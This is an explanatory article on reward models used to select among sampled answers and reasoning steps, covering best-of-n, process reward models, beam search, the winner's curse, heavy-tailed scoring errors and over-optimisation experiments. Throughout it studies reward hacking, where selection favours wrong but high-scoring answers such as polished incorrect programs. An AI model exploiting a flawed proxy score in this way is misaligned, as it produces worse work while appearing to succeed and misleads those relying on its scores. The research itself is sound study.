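# Whether reward-model errors compound when AI systems search over long chains of reasoning

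## Reward models, search and what "compounding" means

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it, so two runs on the same question can end in different answers. Since the early 2020s, researchers have used this variation to get better reasoning out of the same model. This base model attempts a problem many times, a second model called the reward model scores the attempts, and the researchers keep the attempt with the highest score.

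Reward models make mistakes. Choosing the highest-scoring answer tends to select good answers, but also ones whose scores are too high by accident. Some methods choose once per problem, while others choose at every step of a long solution. Researchers disagree about whether errors accumulate when the choice is repeated at each step.

### Chains, steps and scores

A short problem is enough to show the parts. It comes from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) of OpenAI released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Slightly shortened: Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. How many does each person get? A model might write:

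1. Beth bakes 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies.
2. That makes 8 × 12 = 96 cookies.
3. Each person gets 96 / 16 = 6 cookies.

This written solution is a reasoning chain with three steps, one per line. A chain has T steps, s₁ to s_T, and its first t steps form a prefix. Developers usually split chains at line breaks, so a step is a sentence or a paragraph. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, and harder problems take many more.

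Now suppose the base model writes 8 × 10 = 80 on the second line. The third line becomes 80 / 16 = 5, which correctly divides a wrong number, so there is no good answer to whether the third step is correct. For this reason, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, define correctness for prefixes rather than isolated steps. A prefix is wrong as soon as it contains an error, and so is every extension of it.

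An outcome reward model scores a finished answer. Cobbe and colleagues built one by sampling 100 solutions to each training problem, labeling each solution right or wrong based only on its final number, and training a model to predict the label. These labels are easy to produce but crude, because a solution with faulty reasoning counts as right if its final number is correct.

A process reward model scores each step, or more exactly each prefix. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds at DeepMind, using human labels on 1,560 solutions. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Their graders labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, and training used only the labels up to and including the first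 wrong step. In the incorrect cookie solution, the first line would get a positive label, the second a negative one, and the third none.

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) generates labels automatically. It has a language model complete the solution from a given prefix several times (eight in the paper) and checks each final answer. Each completion is called a rollout. If seven of the eight rollouts from "8 dozen cookies" reach the correct answer, 6, the step gets a soft label of 7/8. A hard label would instead be 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise.

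The soft label estimates the value function, which is the expected final reward when the base model completes a given prefix. This is written V(s₁…s_t) = E[r | s₁…s_t], where r is the reward of the finished chain, here 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) describe the usual way of learning it in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*. A developer collects prefixes with the rewards their rollouts earned, then fits a model V̂ to minimize the average of (V̂ − r)². With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, V̂ converges to V. In practice, V̂ differs from V because the samples are finite, the model cannot represent V exactly, and the fitting stops short of the optimum.

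Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate of a prefix's value. If the true value is 0.5, the soft label has a standard error of about 0.18. Hard labels are worse for weak steps. If the base model succeeds from a prefix only one time in ten, there is still a 57% chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds and the prefix is labelled 1. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) criticises existing methods for reducing this limited evidence to a single number, and trains a model that also estimates how reliable its score is.

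*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which describes work at Alibaba, reports a further difficulty. Predicting whether a solution will succeed is different from judging whether its steps so far are correct. A model that writes "80 cookies" may notice the mistake later and recover, while a model with a flawless prefix may still fail. The team trained one reward model on 860,000 rollout-labelled samples and another on 264,000 human-labelled ones. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, the rollout-trained model had an average F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy on faulty and on sound solutions) of 40.1, against 56.5 for the model trained on human labels. But the rollout-trained model did slightly better at choosing the best of eight answers, scoring 65.9% against 64.9%. This reversal makes some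 sense, because search needs to know where a prefix is likely to lead, and a forecast can be useful for that even when it is poor at identifying errors.

Outcome and process models also differ less than their names suggest. Cobbe and colleagues trained their outcome model to predict, after every token, whether the final solution would be marked correct, and they noted that this amounts to a value function.

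### Selecting among answers and among steps

A verifier is anything that judges whether an answer or step is right. Reward models, unit tests for code and proof checkers are all verifiers. A verifier's false-positive rate is the chance that it accepts a wrong answer. The proxy reward is the score that a system optimises, and the true reward (called the gold reward in some experiments) is the quality that the score is meant to track.

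The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which generates n complete answers and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. A process reward model scores each step, so these scores must first be combined into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, and Wang and colleagues take the minimum. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses the score after the last step. The choice matters more for long chains. A hundred steps scored 0.99 each multiply to 0.37, so a product penalises length even when every step scores well.

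Three quantities describe how much selection could improve results and how much of that improvement a system achieves. Suppose the base model solves the cookie problem one time in four.

- *Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. For this problem the chance of at least one right answer in eight is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. A perfect verifier would achieve that, and a reward model usually achieves less.
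- The *coverage coefficient* compares the base model with a target policy, meaning the distribution of answers that a designer would like to have. It is the largest factor by which the target makes any answer more likely than the base model does. If the target is "the base model's right answers, in their original proportions", each right answer becomes four times as likely and the coefficient is 4. Roughly that many samples are needed per acceptable answer.
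- *KL divergence* measures how far selection has moved the output distribution from the base model's. It is the average, over the new distribution, of the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, and its unit is the nat. For the same target it is ln 4, about 1.39 nats.

Step-by-step search uses the reward model before solutions are complete. Its most common form is beam search. Snell and colleagues sample N candidates for the first step, score them, keep the best N/M, sample M continuations from each one kept, and repeat until the solutions end or 40 rounds have passed. With N = 16 and M = 4, each round keeps four prefixes and samples four continuations from each. In the cookie problem, the second round might produce some prefixes with "96 cookies" and others with "80 cookies". If the reward model gives higher scores to the prefixes with 80, the beam can lose every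 prefix with 96, and plain beam search cannot recover them. Step-by-step search makes about T such selections per problem, while best-of-n makes one.

A less aggressive variant samples the next step with probability proportional to the base model's probability for that step times V̂, the estimated value of the resulting prefix. Rohatgi and colleagues show that with the exact value function, this produces exactly the target distribution for chains of any length. Any failure of the procedure therefore starts with errors in V̂.

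All of this leaves the base model's weights unchanged. Reward models are also used for reinforcement learning, which *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats separately. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust the weights so that the model writes text with higher scores. Each update changes what the model will write next and can train the reward model's errors into the model. Selection at inference has no lasting effect on the model, and it can return only text that the base model already had some chance of writing. Wang and colleagues used their method for both. On MATH, a set of competition problems, reinforcement learning raised one model's accuracy from 28.6% to 33.0%, and selection among the trained model's answers raised it to 43.5%. Below, "search" and "selection" refer only to methods that keep the weights fixed.

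### The dispute

The pessimistic position is called the curse of horizon, where the horizon is the number of steps. Rohatgi and colleagues call it a folklore principle that long horizons amplify learning errors, and describe it in imitation learning, model-based reinforcement learning, multi-hop reasoning, dynamical systems, the numerical solution of differential equations and language modelling. In each of these fields, a system acts on its own earlier output, so a small early error carries it into situations its training covered poorly, where the next error is more likely.

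Reward models seem vulnerable to the same loop. Search favors unusual, high-scoring prefixes, and *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) warns that process reward models can be inaccurate on complex or unfamiliar tasks and can systematically give scores that are too high. Lightman and colleagues started from a related worry about the base model, that one logical error can derail a much longer solution.

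Reward models known to be imperfect have nonetheless worked well in practice, starting with Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, which helped about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) ask why approximate reward models seem to be enough for large improvements when small inaccuracies would be expected to accumulate over a long chain. They conclude that a reward model is good enough if its inconsistency from one step to the next shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Rohatgi and colleagues' results support both sides. They prove that small errors can ruin simple step-by-step sampling, but also that a method able to backtrack avoids the problem.

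Part of the disagreement comes from different baselines. Take a base model that makes a fatal error in 5% of steps, and suppose that selection cuts this to 2%. If errors are independent and nothing can repair them, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 0.6% of the time without selection and 13% of the time with it. Someone who watches accuracy fall as chains get longer will see errors compounding. Someone who compares the system with its unaided base model will see a twentyfold gain. Both would be right. (Real chains are kinder than this arithmetic wherever a model can notice and fix its own slips.)

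### Three meanings of "compound"

The other part of the disagreement is about what "compound" means. People use the word for at least three effects, and evidence about one may tell us little about the others.

**Over-optimisation** occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising as a system compares more answers, while the true reward stalls or falls. It depends on the number of candidates and needs no chain of reasoning, so it can happen in a single selection among one-line answers. Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy rise up to about 400 candidates per problem and then start to drop, and suggested that a wide enough search finds wrong solutions that get high scores. This doesn't always happen. In a test with 1,860 solutions per problem, the process reward model of Lightman and colleagues widened its lead over majority voting (taking the most common final answer) as the number of candidates grew.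 *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) derives both patterns from the upper tails of the score distributions, where either right or wrong answers may dominate.

**Amplification** is the growth of the final error beyond the error of any single score as a chain gains steps or selections. It can happen even when the number of candidates per step stays small and fixed. The 2% that became 87% over 100 steps is the simplest case. Amplification could occur without over-optimisation at any one step, and a best-of-n system could over-optimise badly while making only one selection.

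**Drift** is the least intuitive of the three, because nothing visibly goes wrong. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with strings of the letters a, b and c, where any string without a c is acceptable and the target is to sample all acceptable strings with equal probability. Suppose the estimated value is exact except that it is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is an a. A system that samples letter by letter will then choose a with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 52.4%, instead of 50%. Every string it writes is still acceptable, and the bias is hard to notice in a string of 100 letters. In a string of 10,000, however, the expected surplus is about 238 a's, nearly five standard deviations, so the system's typical output looks almost nothing like a typical draw from the target.

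Whether drift matters depends on the task. It is harmless in the cookie problem, where any sound route to 6 will do, but a skewed sample is a defect for someone generating varied test cases for a program. This also affects how to read the theory, because Rohatgi and colleagues and Zhu and Lu state many of their results in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of outputs. The right answers form one such set, so a small distance from a target that is always right guarantees high accuracy. But high accuracy does not guarantee a small distance. In the strings example, the distance can approach its maximum of 1 while accuracy stays at 100%.

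## How picking the best of n answers magnifies scoring errors

Best-of-n makes a single selection, so errors can't build up from step to step. Any harm comes from comparing many scores and keeping the largest, which always makes the winning score less trustworthy than an ordinary score. Rare, very large errors mostly determine whether the winning answer is also worse.

### Why the winner's score is too high

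An answer's score is its true reward plus a scoring error. Suppose n answers are equally good, and their errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is correct on average, but picking the highest one creates a bias because it selects the answer with the largest error. That error averages 1.54 for 10 answers, 2.51 for 100, and 3.24 for 1,000.

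Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and so overpays. When the candidates differ in quality, some of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which is about choosing among proposed changes to an AI system, gives a formula for the part due to scoring error. If the scores have standard deviation σ and a fraction h² of their variance reflects real differences, the winner's score is too high by (1 − h²)σκ on average, where κ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, such as the 1.54 above.

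This problem can occur even with a single candidate if it must pass a threshold. In the same paper's calculation, a change does harm of size e, is measured with normal noise of standard deviation e, and is accepted only if the measurement is positive. The accepted measurements are too high by 1.53e on average.

An inflated score doesn't have to mean a worse answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the relevant formula for the case where R and ε are independent and both normal:

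E[R | S = s] = E[R] + (s − E[R] − E[ε]) · Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(ε))

The winner's lead over the average score splits between true reward and error in proportion to their variances. If both have mean 0 and variance 1, the split is even:

| Answers compared | Winner's average score | True reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

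The error column grows with n, so the score becomes a less accurate estimate of quality. But the answers also keep improving. Under these assumptions, true reward always rises with the proxy, so a larger n never lowers true reward.

However, Gao and colleagues saw true reward rise and then fall in their experiments, so at least one of the assumptions must have failed. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, a reward model may learn to favor length without limit, and picking the best of many answers then favors ones that are too long to be useful.

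### Only the top of the ranking matters

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study best-of-n through ranks instead of scores. Imagine sorting every answer the base model might give to a problem by its score. Let u be an answer's place in this order, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers at that place. For a right-or-wrong problem, Q(0.99) is the share of right answers among those at the 99th percentile of scores. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then

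V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n uⁿ⁻¹ du

(This V is not the value function of a partial answer.) An answer at place u wins only if the other n − 1 answers all rank below it, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n answers could win, so the weight is n uⁿ⁻¹. When n is 1, the weight is the same everywhere and V is the base model's average. At n = 64, 47% of the weight lies above the 99th percentile.

Khalaf and colleagues had already used this quantile set-up. Gui and colleagues add an account of how one more answer changes the true reward. A new answer matters only if it beats the current best, and the true reward then changes by the difference in Q between their two quantiles. The chance that the current best lies below quantile u and answer n + 1 lies above it is uⁿ(1 − u), which is largest at u = n/(n + 1). The effect of going from 99 answers to 100 therefore depends mostly on the slope of Q near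 the 99th percentile.

V can therefore fall only if Q falls somewhere, and it has no more turning points than Q. If Q rises to one peak and then declines, so does V, and a developer can safely stop at the first n where another answer brings no gain. Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible curves: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. They state that V turns at most once, but the newer theorem guarantees this only if Q turns at most once. An average over easy and hard problems whose peaks are in different places can turn more often.

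Even rare scoring errors can bend Q at the top. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong but gets a higher score from the reward model than all the others. Best-of-n returns such an answer whenever the sample contains one. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1% at n = 10, 9.5% at n = 100 and 63% at n = 1,000.

Now suppose the reward model is otherwise perfect, and the base model is right one time in four, as in the cookie problem. Accuracy rises from 25% with one answer to 97.7% at n = 20, where the sample almost certainly contains a right answer. After that, extra answers mainly raise the chance of drawing a wrong answer that the reward model scores above the right ones. Accuracy falls to 90% at n = 100 and 37% at n = 1,000, and approaches zero as n grows.

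Ordinary tests of reward models would barely detect this defect, because they usually measure how often the model scores the better of two answers higher, and a flaw in 0.1% of answers hardly changes that figure. Gui and colleagues prove a general bound for right-or-wrong problems. If two reward models have the same Q except in the top fraction δ of the ranking, their best-of-n accuracies differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. A flaw confined to that top fraction therefore has little effect on accuracy when n is far below 1/δ, but it can dominate the result when n is far above 1/δ.

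### Why the largest errors decide

Real errors are rarely all-or-nothing like this. In general, what matters is how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger, which statisticians describe by the tail of the error distribution. Gui and colleagues classify tails for scores of the form S = R + ε, where R is bounded and the error ε is independent of R.

Suppose that right answers have R = 1 and wrong answers have R = 0. A right answer scores 10 if its error is 9, and a wrong one scores 10 if its error is 10. A score of 10 is therefore good evidence that an answer is right only if an error of 10 is much rarer than an error of 9. In general, if p is the density of the errors, a score of s multiplies the odds that the answer is right by p(s − 1)/p(s).

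The table applies this to a base model that is right 25% of the time and gives the chance that an answer with a given score is right. The distributions have different spreads, so the trend within each row matters more than the comparison between rows.

| Error distribution | Score 2 | Score 4 | Score 10 | Score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 60% | 92% | over 99.9% | about 100% |
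| Laplace, scale 1 | 48% | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 51% | 46% | 33% | 26% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 on right answers and 1.5 on wrong ones | 42% | 16% | under 0.1% | about 0% |

If scoring errors follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, each extra unit of error reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last. A very high score therefore almost certainly comes from a right answer, and accuracy keeps improving as n grows. The improvement is slow because the highest of n scores grows only about as fast as the square root of log n.

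Laplace errors have a density proportional to e^(−|ε|/b), so each extra unit of error is less likely by the same factor. Past a certain point, a higher score gives no further information about whether an answer is correct. Accuracy therefore levels off above the base model's average but below 100%, and generating more answers after that neither raises nor lowers it.

Student's t is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are far more common than in a normal one. An error of 100 is nearly as likely as an error of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence that the answer is good. As n grows, accuracy rises at first and then falls back towards the base model's 25%. Because of this fall, if any finite n beats a random choice, some finite n must be the best. At very large n, the computation spent on selection is wasted, since the result is no better or worse than picking an answer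 at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) had found much the same division in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They suggest a rough limit on selection when the error has a thick enough tail. If score and true quality have a correlation of 0.99, selecting more narrowly than the top 14%, or about the best of seven, can be counterproductive. Safely taking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Selection can be far stronger when errors are normally distributed.

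In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) drop the upper limit on true reward and study a system that accepts only answers scoring above a rising threshold. If the scoring error is independent of true reward and light-tailed (slightly lighter than Laplace), expected true reward grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is independent but heavy-tailed, with a tail sufficiently heavier than that of true reward, expected true reward returns to the base model's average, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

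They mainly study training with a KL penalty, which is meant to stop a model from exploiting reward errors by keeping it close to the base model. The penalty can fail when those errors are heavy-tailed. A policy can shift a tiny probability, c/t, onto outputs that score above t. This raises the average score by about c, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. The resulting policy earns a high proxy reward but looks almost identical to the base model and is no more useful.

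Kwa and colleagues suggest that developers can sometimes rescale a heavy-tailed reward to give it light tails. That may help in training, but it does not help best-of-n, because any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves the same answer with the highest score.

Tests of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, found mostly light-tailed scores. Scores on 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores on random strings of tokens. The larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. A targeted search found some high-scoring strings, but a chat model would almost never write them, so they would almost never be among the answers best-of-n chooses from. Light-tailed scores make it likely, but not certain, that the errors are light-tailed too.

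### Errors that are larger on bad answers

Light tails guarantee improvement only when errors are independent of quality. The last row of the table shows a case where they are not. Right answers still score higher on average, and all errors are normally distributed, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. Among very high scores, this extra spread matters more than the difference in averages, so nearly all answers that score that high are wrong, and best-of-n ends up doing worse than random choice.

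Gui and colleagues study scoring errors that are normally distributed, with a spread that depends on the answer's true reward. They prove that as n grows, the expected true reward of the highest-scoring answer approaches whichever reward level has the noisiest scores. Selection therefore works well if the best answers have the noisiest scores, but converges on the worst answers if the noise is greatest there.

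For two normal score distributions, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* estimates when the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one:

n* ≈ exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)]

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the scores. In the table's last row the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, so n* is about 7. If the standard deviation on wrong answers were 1.2 instead of 1.5, n* would be about 270,000. A modest change in spread can thus decide whether the problem appears almost at once or practically never.

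Kwa and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which true reward follows a standard normal distribution. Scores for answers within one standard deviation of the average have normally distributed errors with variance 4, and scores for all other answers have no error. The errors average zero at every level of quality, and their tails are light. Still, an extremely high score almost always belongs to a mediocre answer with a lucky error, because extraordinary answers are much rarer. As the score required for selection rises, expected true reward eventually falls back toward the average. Kwa and colleagues think a similar dependence of errors on answer quality explains why true reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, even though open reward models appear light-tailed.

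In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) conclude that dependence between the goal and the error does not change the nature of Goodhart's effect when both have light tails. This sounds like the opposite conclusion, but the examples above show that it cannot be a general guarantee that true reward keeps rising. With heavy tails, the damage can be unlimited. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct errors that average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but have the heaviest tails on the worst outcomes. If quality has no lower limit, selection then makes the expected result infinitely bad.

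### Tests on simulated and real scores

Gui and colleagues first checked their classification on simulated data. They tested all 162 combinations of three distributions of true reward, nine kinds of error and six levels of correlation between score and reward, drawing 20,000 sets of 512 candidates for each. The main 54 combinations used a true reward spread evenly between two limits, as the theory requires. Of these, 24 showed a statistically supported decline, 20 kept improving up to n = 512, and 10 levelled off or were inconclusive.

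All 24 declines came from the four heaviest-tailed error distributions, and they occurred at every level of correlation. A higher correlation delayed the decline but did not prevent it. For the heaviest tail, the peak moved from n = 12 at a correlation of 0.5 to n = 32 at 0.95. The lightest-tailed t distribution, with 30 degrees of freedom, showed no decline within 512 candidates, although the theory implies that it eventually must.

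Twelve further conditions had scoring errors whose spread depended on answer quality. When the spread grew with true reward, performance peaked at n = 512 in all six conditions. When the spread was largest for the worst answers, performance declined in four of six, and in the most severe case best-of-n did worse than choosing at random. In one failing condition, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so a reward model can score reasonably well on an ordinary test and still fail badly at picking the best of many answers.

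The second experiment used real answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, wrote 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 (a subset of MATH) and the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. Four reward models scored each answer twice, once with the question and once without it. When the reward models saw the question, the data did not support a decline in any of the accuracy curves.

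The one clear failure came when Tulu-3 8B ranked MATH-500 answers without the question. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then fell by six percentage points by n = 256. The top 1% of answers in its ranking were correct 3.1 points less often than the average answer, whereas the top 1% when it had the question were correct 5.4 points more often.

Two controls make it doubtful that the missing question caused the failure. One replaced the question with a placeholder, and the other paired each answer with the wrong question. Neither produced a supported decline. The original answer-only test had also changed the format by presenting the answer as if a user had written it, and that unfamiliar format may account for much of the failure.

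The third experiment is closer to ordinary use. It drew on public data with 32 answers per problem from four 2024 language models, on five tasks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming. It tested 13 reward models on each task. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on the programming task.

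Only one of these six reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, clearly showed selection going too far. Its results improved at first, peaked at n = 2, and lost 5.9 points by n = 32. Three others clearly did harm from the start, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points. All six were also poor at simple comparisons on this task, ranking between 39% and 54% of pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%, so a basic test would have revealed the problem. Within the margin of error, the quality of the top answers was no better than this pairwise accuracy at predicting where a limit on n would help. The subtler failure, in which a reward model ranks answers well overall but puts bad ones at the top, appeared clearly only in the simulations.

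The highest-scoring wrong programs tended to look polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to be valid Python, define the requested function and include documentation. The failures also depended on which model wrote the programs. Eurus-RM-7B's top choices were 13 points better than average among programs by Llama 3 8B, but 13 points worse among those by Claude 3 Haiku. A value of n that is safe with one base model may therefore be unsafe with another, even when the reward model is the same.

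Pools of 32 or 256 answers are too small to show much about rarer errors. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* uses 10,000 answers per problem across 2,878 pairings of a problem and a base model, scored by six reward models. In every setting of its detailed comparison, right answers scored higher on average than wrong ones. But for five of the six reward models, the scores of wrong answers varied more in every setting, which is the warning sign described in the previous section.

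Overall accuracy nevertheless kept rising. With one 8-billion-parameter reward model, it went from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5% at n = 8,192. On the cases where selection backfired, accuracy fell from about 16% to 5%. That fall is expected, because those cases are failures by definition, but it shows that a rising average can hide problems on which more sampling hurts. At n = 8,192 the result also depends largely on the few highest-scoring answers in each pool, so the exact figures for single problems are somewhat uncertain.

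Measuring accuracy up to some n cannot rule out a decline at larger n. Gui and colleagues prove that for any measured accuracy curve, another curve exists that matches it as closely as one likes up to that n and later returns to the average. Suppose one answer in 100,000 is wrong but gets the highest possible score from the reward model. Such an answer wins 1% of the time at n = 1,000, which most experiments would miss, and 63% of the time at n = 100,000. If these answers were half as common, they would still win about as often at twice the n.

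## What the over-optimisation experiments measured

To measure a fall in true reward, an experimenter needs thousands of answers per question and a reliable judgement of the ones selected. Human ratings are too slow and expensive for that, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters. Later experiments have often copied their design.

### A reward model in place of people

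OpenAI had built a 6-billion-parameter reward model for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues treated the reward model's score as the true, or gold, reward. A base model generated pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the team always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 synthetic comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

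Each proxy then picked the best of n answers, and the gold model scored the pick. One sample of N answers is enough for every n up to N. If the answers are sorted from lowest to highest proxy score and n of them are drawn at random, the answer in place i has the highest proxy score of those n with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Averaging the gold scores with these probabilities as weights gives the expected gold score of the pick.

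The obvious weakness is that the gold model is only another reward model. One sample question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a proxy with 12 million parameters chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it chose a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it chose a description of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, although most people would say the sponge was the better answer. The experiments therefore measure how far a small reward model departs from a larger one, and do not detect any mistake that both models make. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the gap between the gold labels and what people want.

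### Counting selection in nats

Gao and colleagues plotted their results against KL divergence instead of n. For best-of-n, the usual formula is the average logarithm of the previous section's weight, n uⁿ⁻¹, over the winning answers:

KL = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.64 nats for the best of 4, 3.6 for the best of 100 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Beyond the first few answers, each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many answers, so large divergences quickly require too much computation. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reached 8.4 nats by generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 hours of A100 processor time.

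Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. It is accurate when no single answer has a noticeable probability. But if the base model has just two possible answers, each with probability one half, selection can at most double the probability of the better one. The true divergence then never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

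For a long written solution the difference is usually small, because the base model almost never writes the same text twice. It is large for short, predictable answers. When Beirami and colleagues asked a language model for the capital of France, the formula was already quite inaccurate at around n = 20.

### The rise and fall of true reward

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that one simple curve fits the average gold reward:

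R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

R is the gain over the base model's average, α sets how fast true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). It returns to the base model's level at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.25, values invented to show the curve's shape.

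| Answers compared | KL (nats) | d | True reward gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten answers. In this example, using seven times as many answers as at the peak loses only 5% of the gain.

The square root makes true reward nearly proportional to d when errors are normally distributed. In the previous section's example, true reward stays between 0.92 and 0.94 times d as the number of answers rises from 10 to 1,000. β measures how far real reward models depart from this straight line.

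The most convincing part of the paper is a prediction, since a formula chosen after seeing the results can fit almost anything. The team chose this curve when they had results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the curve still fit well.

Both α and β changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached higher gold scores. The formula describes an average over many questions, so a single question can behave quite differently, as the riddle did. The team also tried to fit a formula to the proxy scores but did not find a satisfactory one.

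Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models, using a base model of 1.4 billion parameters, a gold model of 7 billion, and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. They reproduced the pattern qualitatively. Gao and colleagues' labels never contradicted the gold model, but human raters often disagree with each other, so Coste and colleagues also flipped 25% of the labels in some runs. With this noise, best-of-n over-optimised even when it used the average score of five reward models.

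### Base model size, and a warning about KL

Gao and colleagues compared base models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started from a higher true reward and gained less from selection, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. They did not see the larger model find the reward model's weak points sooner, though a better base model might be expected to. They compared only two sizes and treated this as a brief look.

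In some newer training experiments, base model size did matter. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories that a second model, the judge, would prefer. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, the largest story writer (8 billion parameters) reached its best gold rating around step 130 of about 460 and then declined. A 4-billion-parameter writer peaked near step 320, and the smaller ones peaked near the end. With judges that gave only a verdict, larger writers simply got better ratings. These experiments involved training rather than selection, so they don't overturn the earlier finding, but they do make it unsafe to assume that base model size never matters.

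The same experiments add to the evidence that an ordinary accuracy test is a poor guide to how a reward model behaves when another model is trained against it. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the verdict-only judges did on a fixed set of stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writer trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak gold rating. The gold model was also a verdict-only judge from the same model family, which may have favored the verdict-only judges, and a limited check with a different judge was inconclusive.

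Gao and colleagues also warned against using KL divergence to compare optimisation methods, a warning that matters for long chains. They ran reinforcement learning against the same proxies and found a different curve, R = d(α − β log d). Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve gold reward and to over-optimise. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike.

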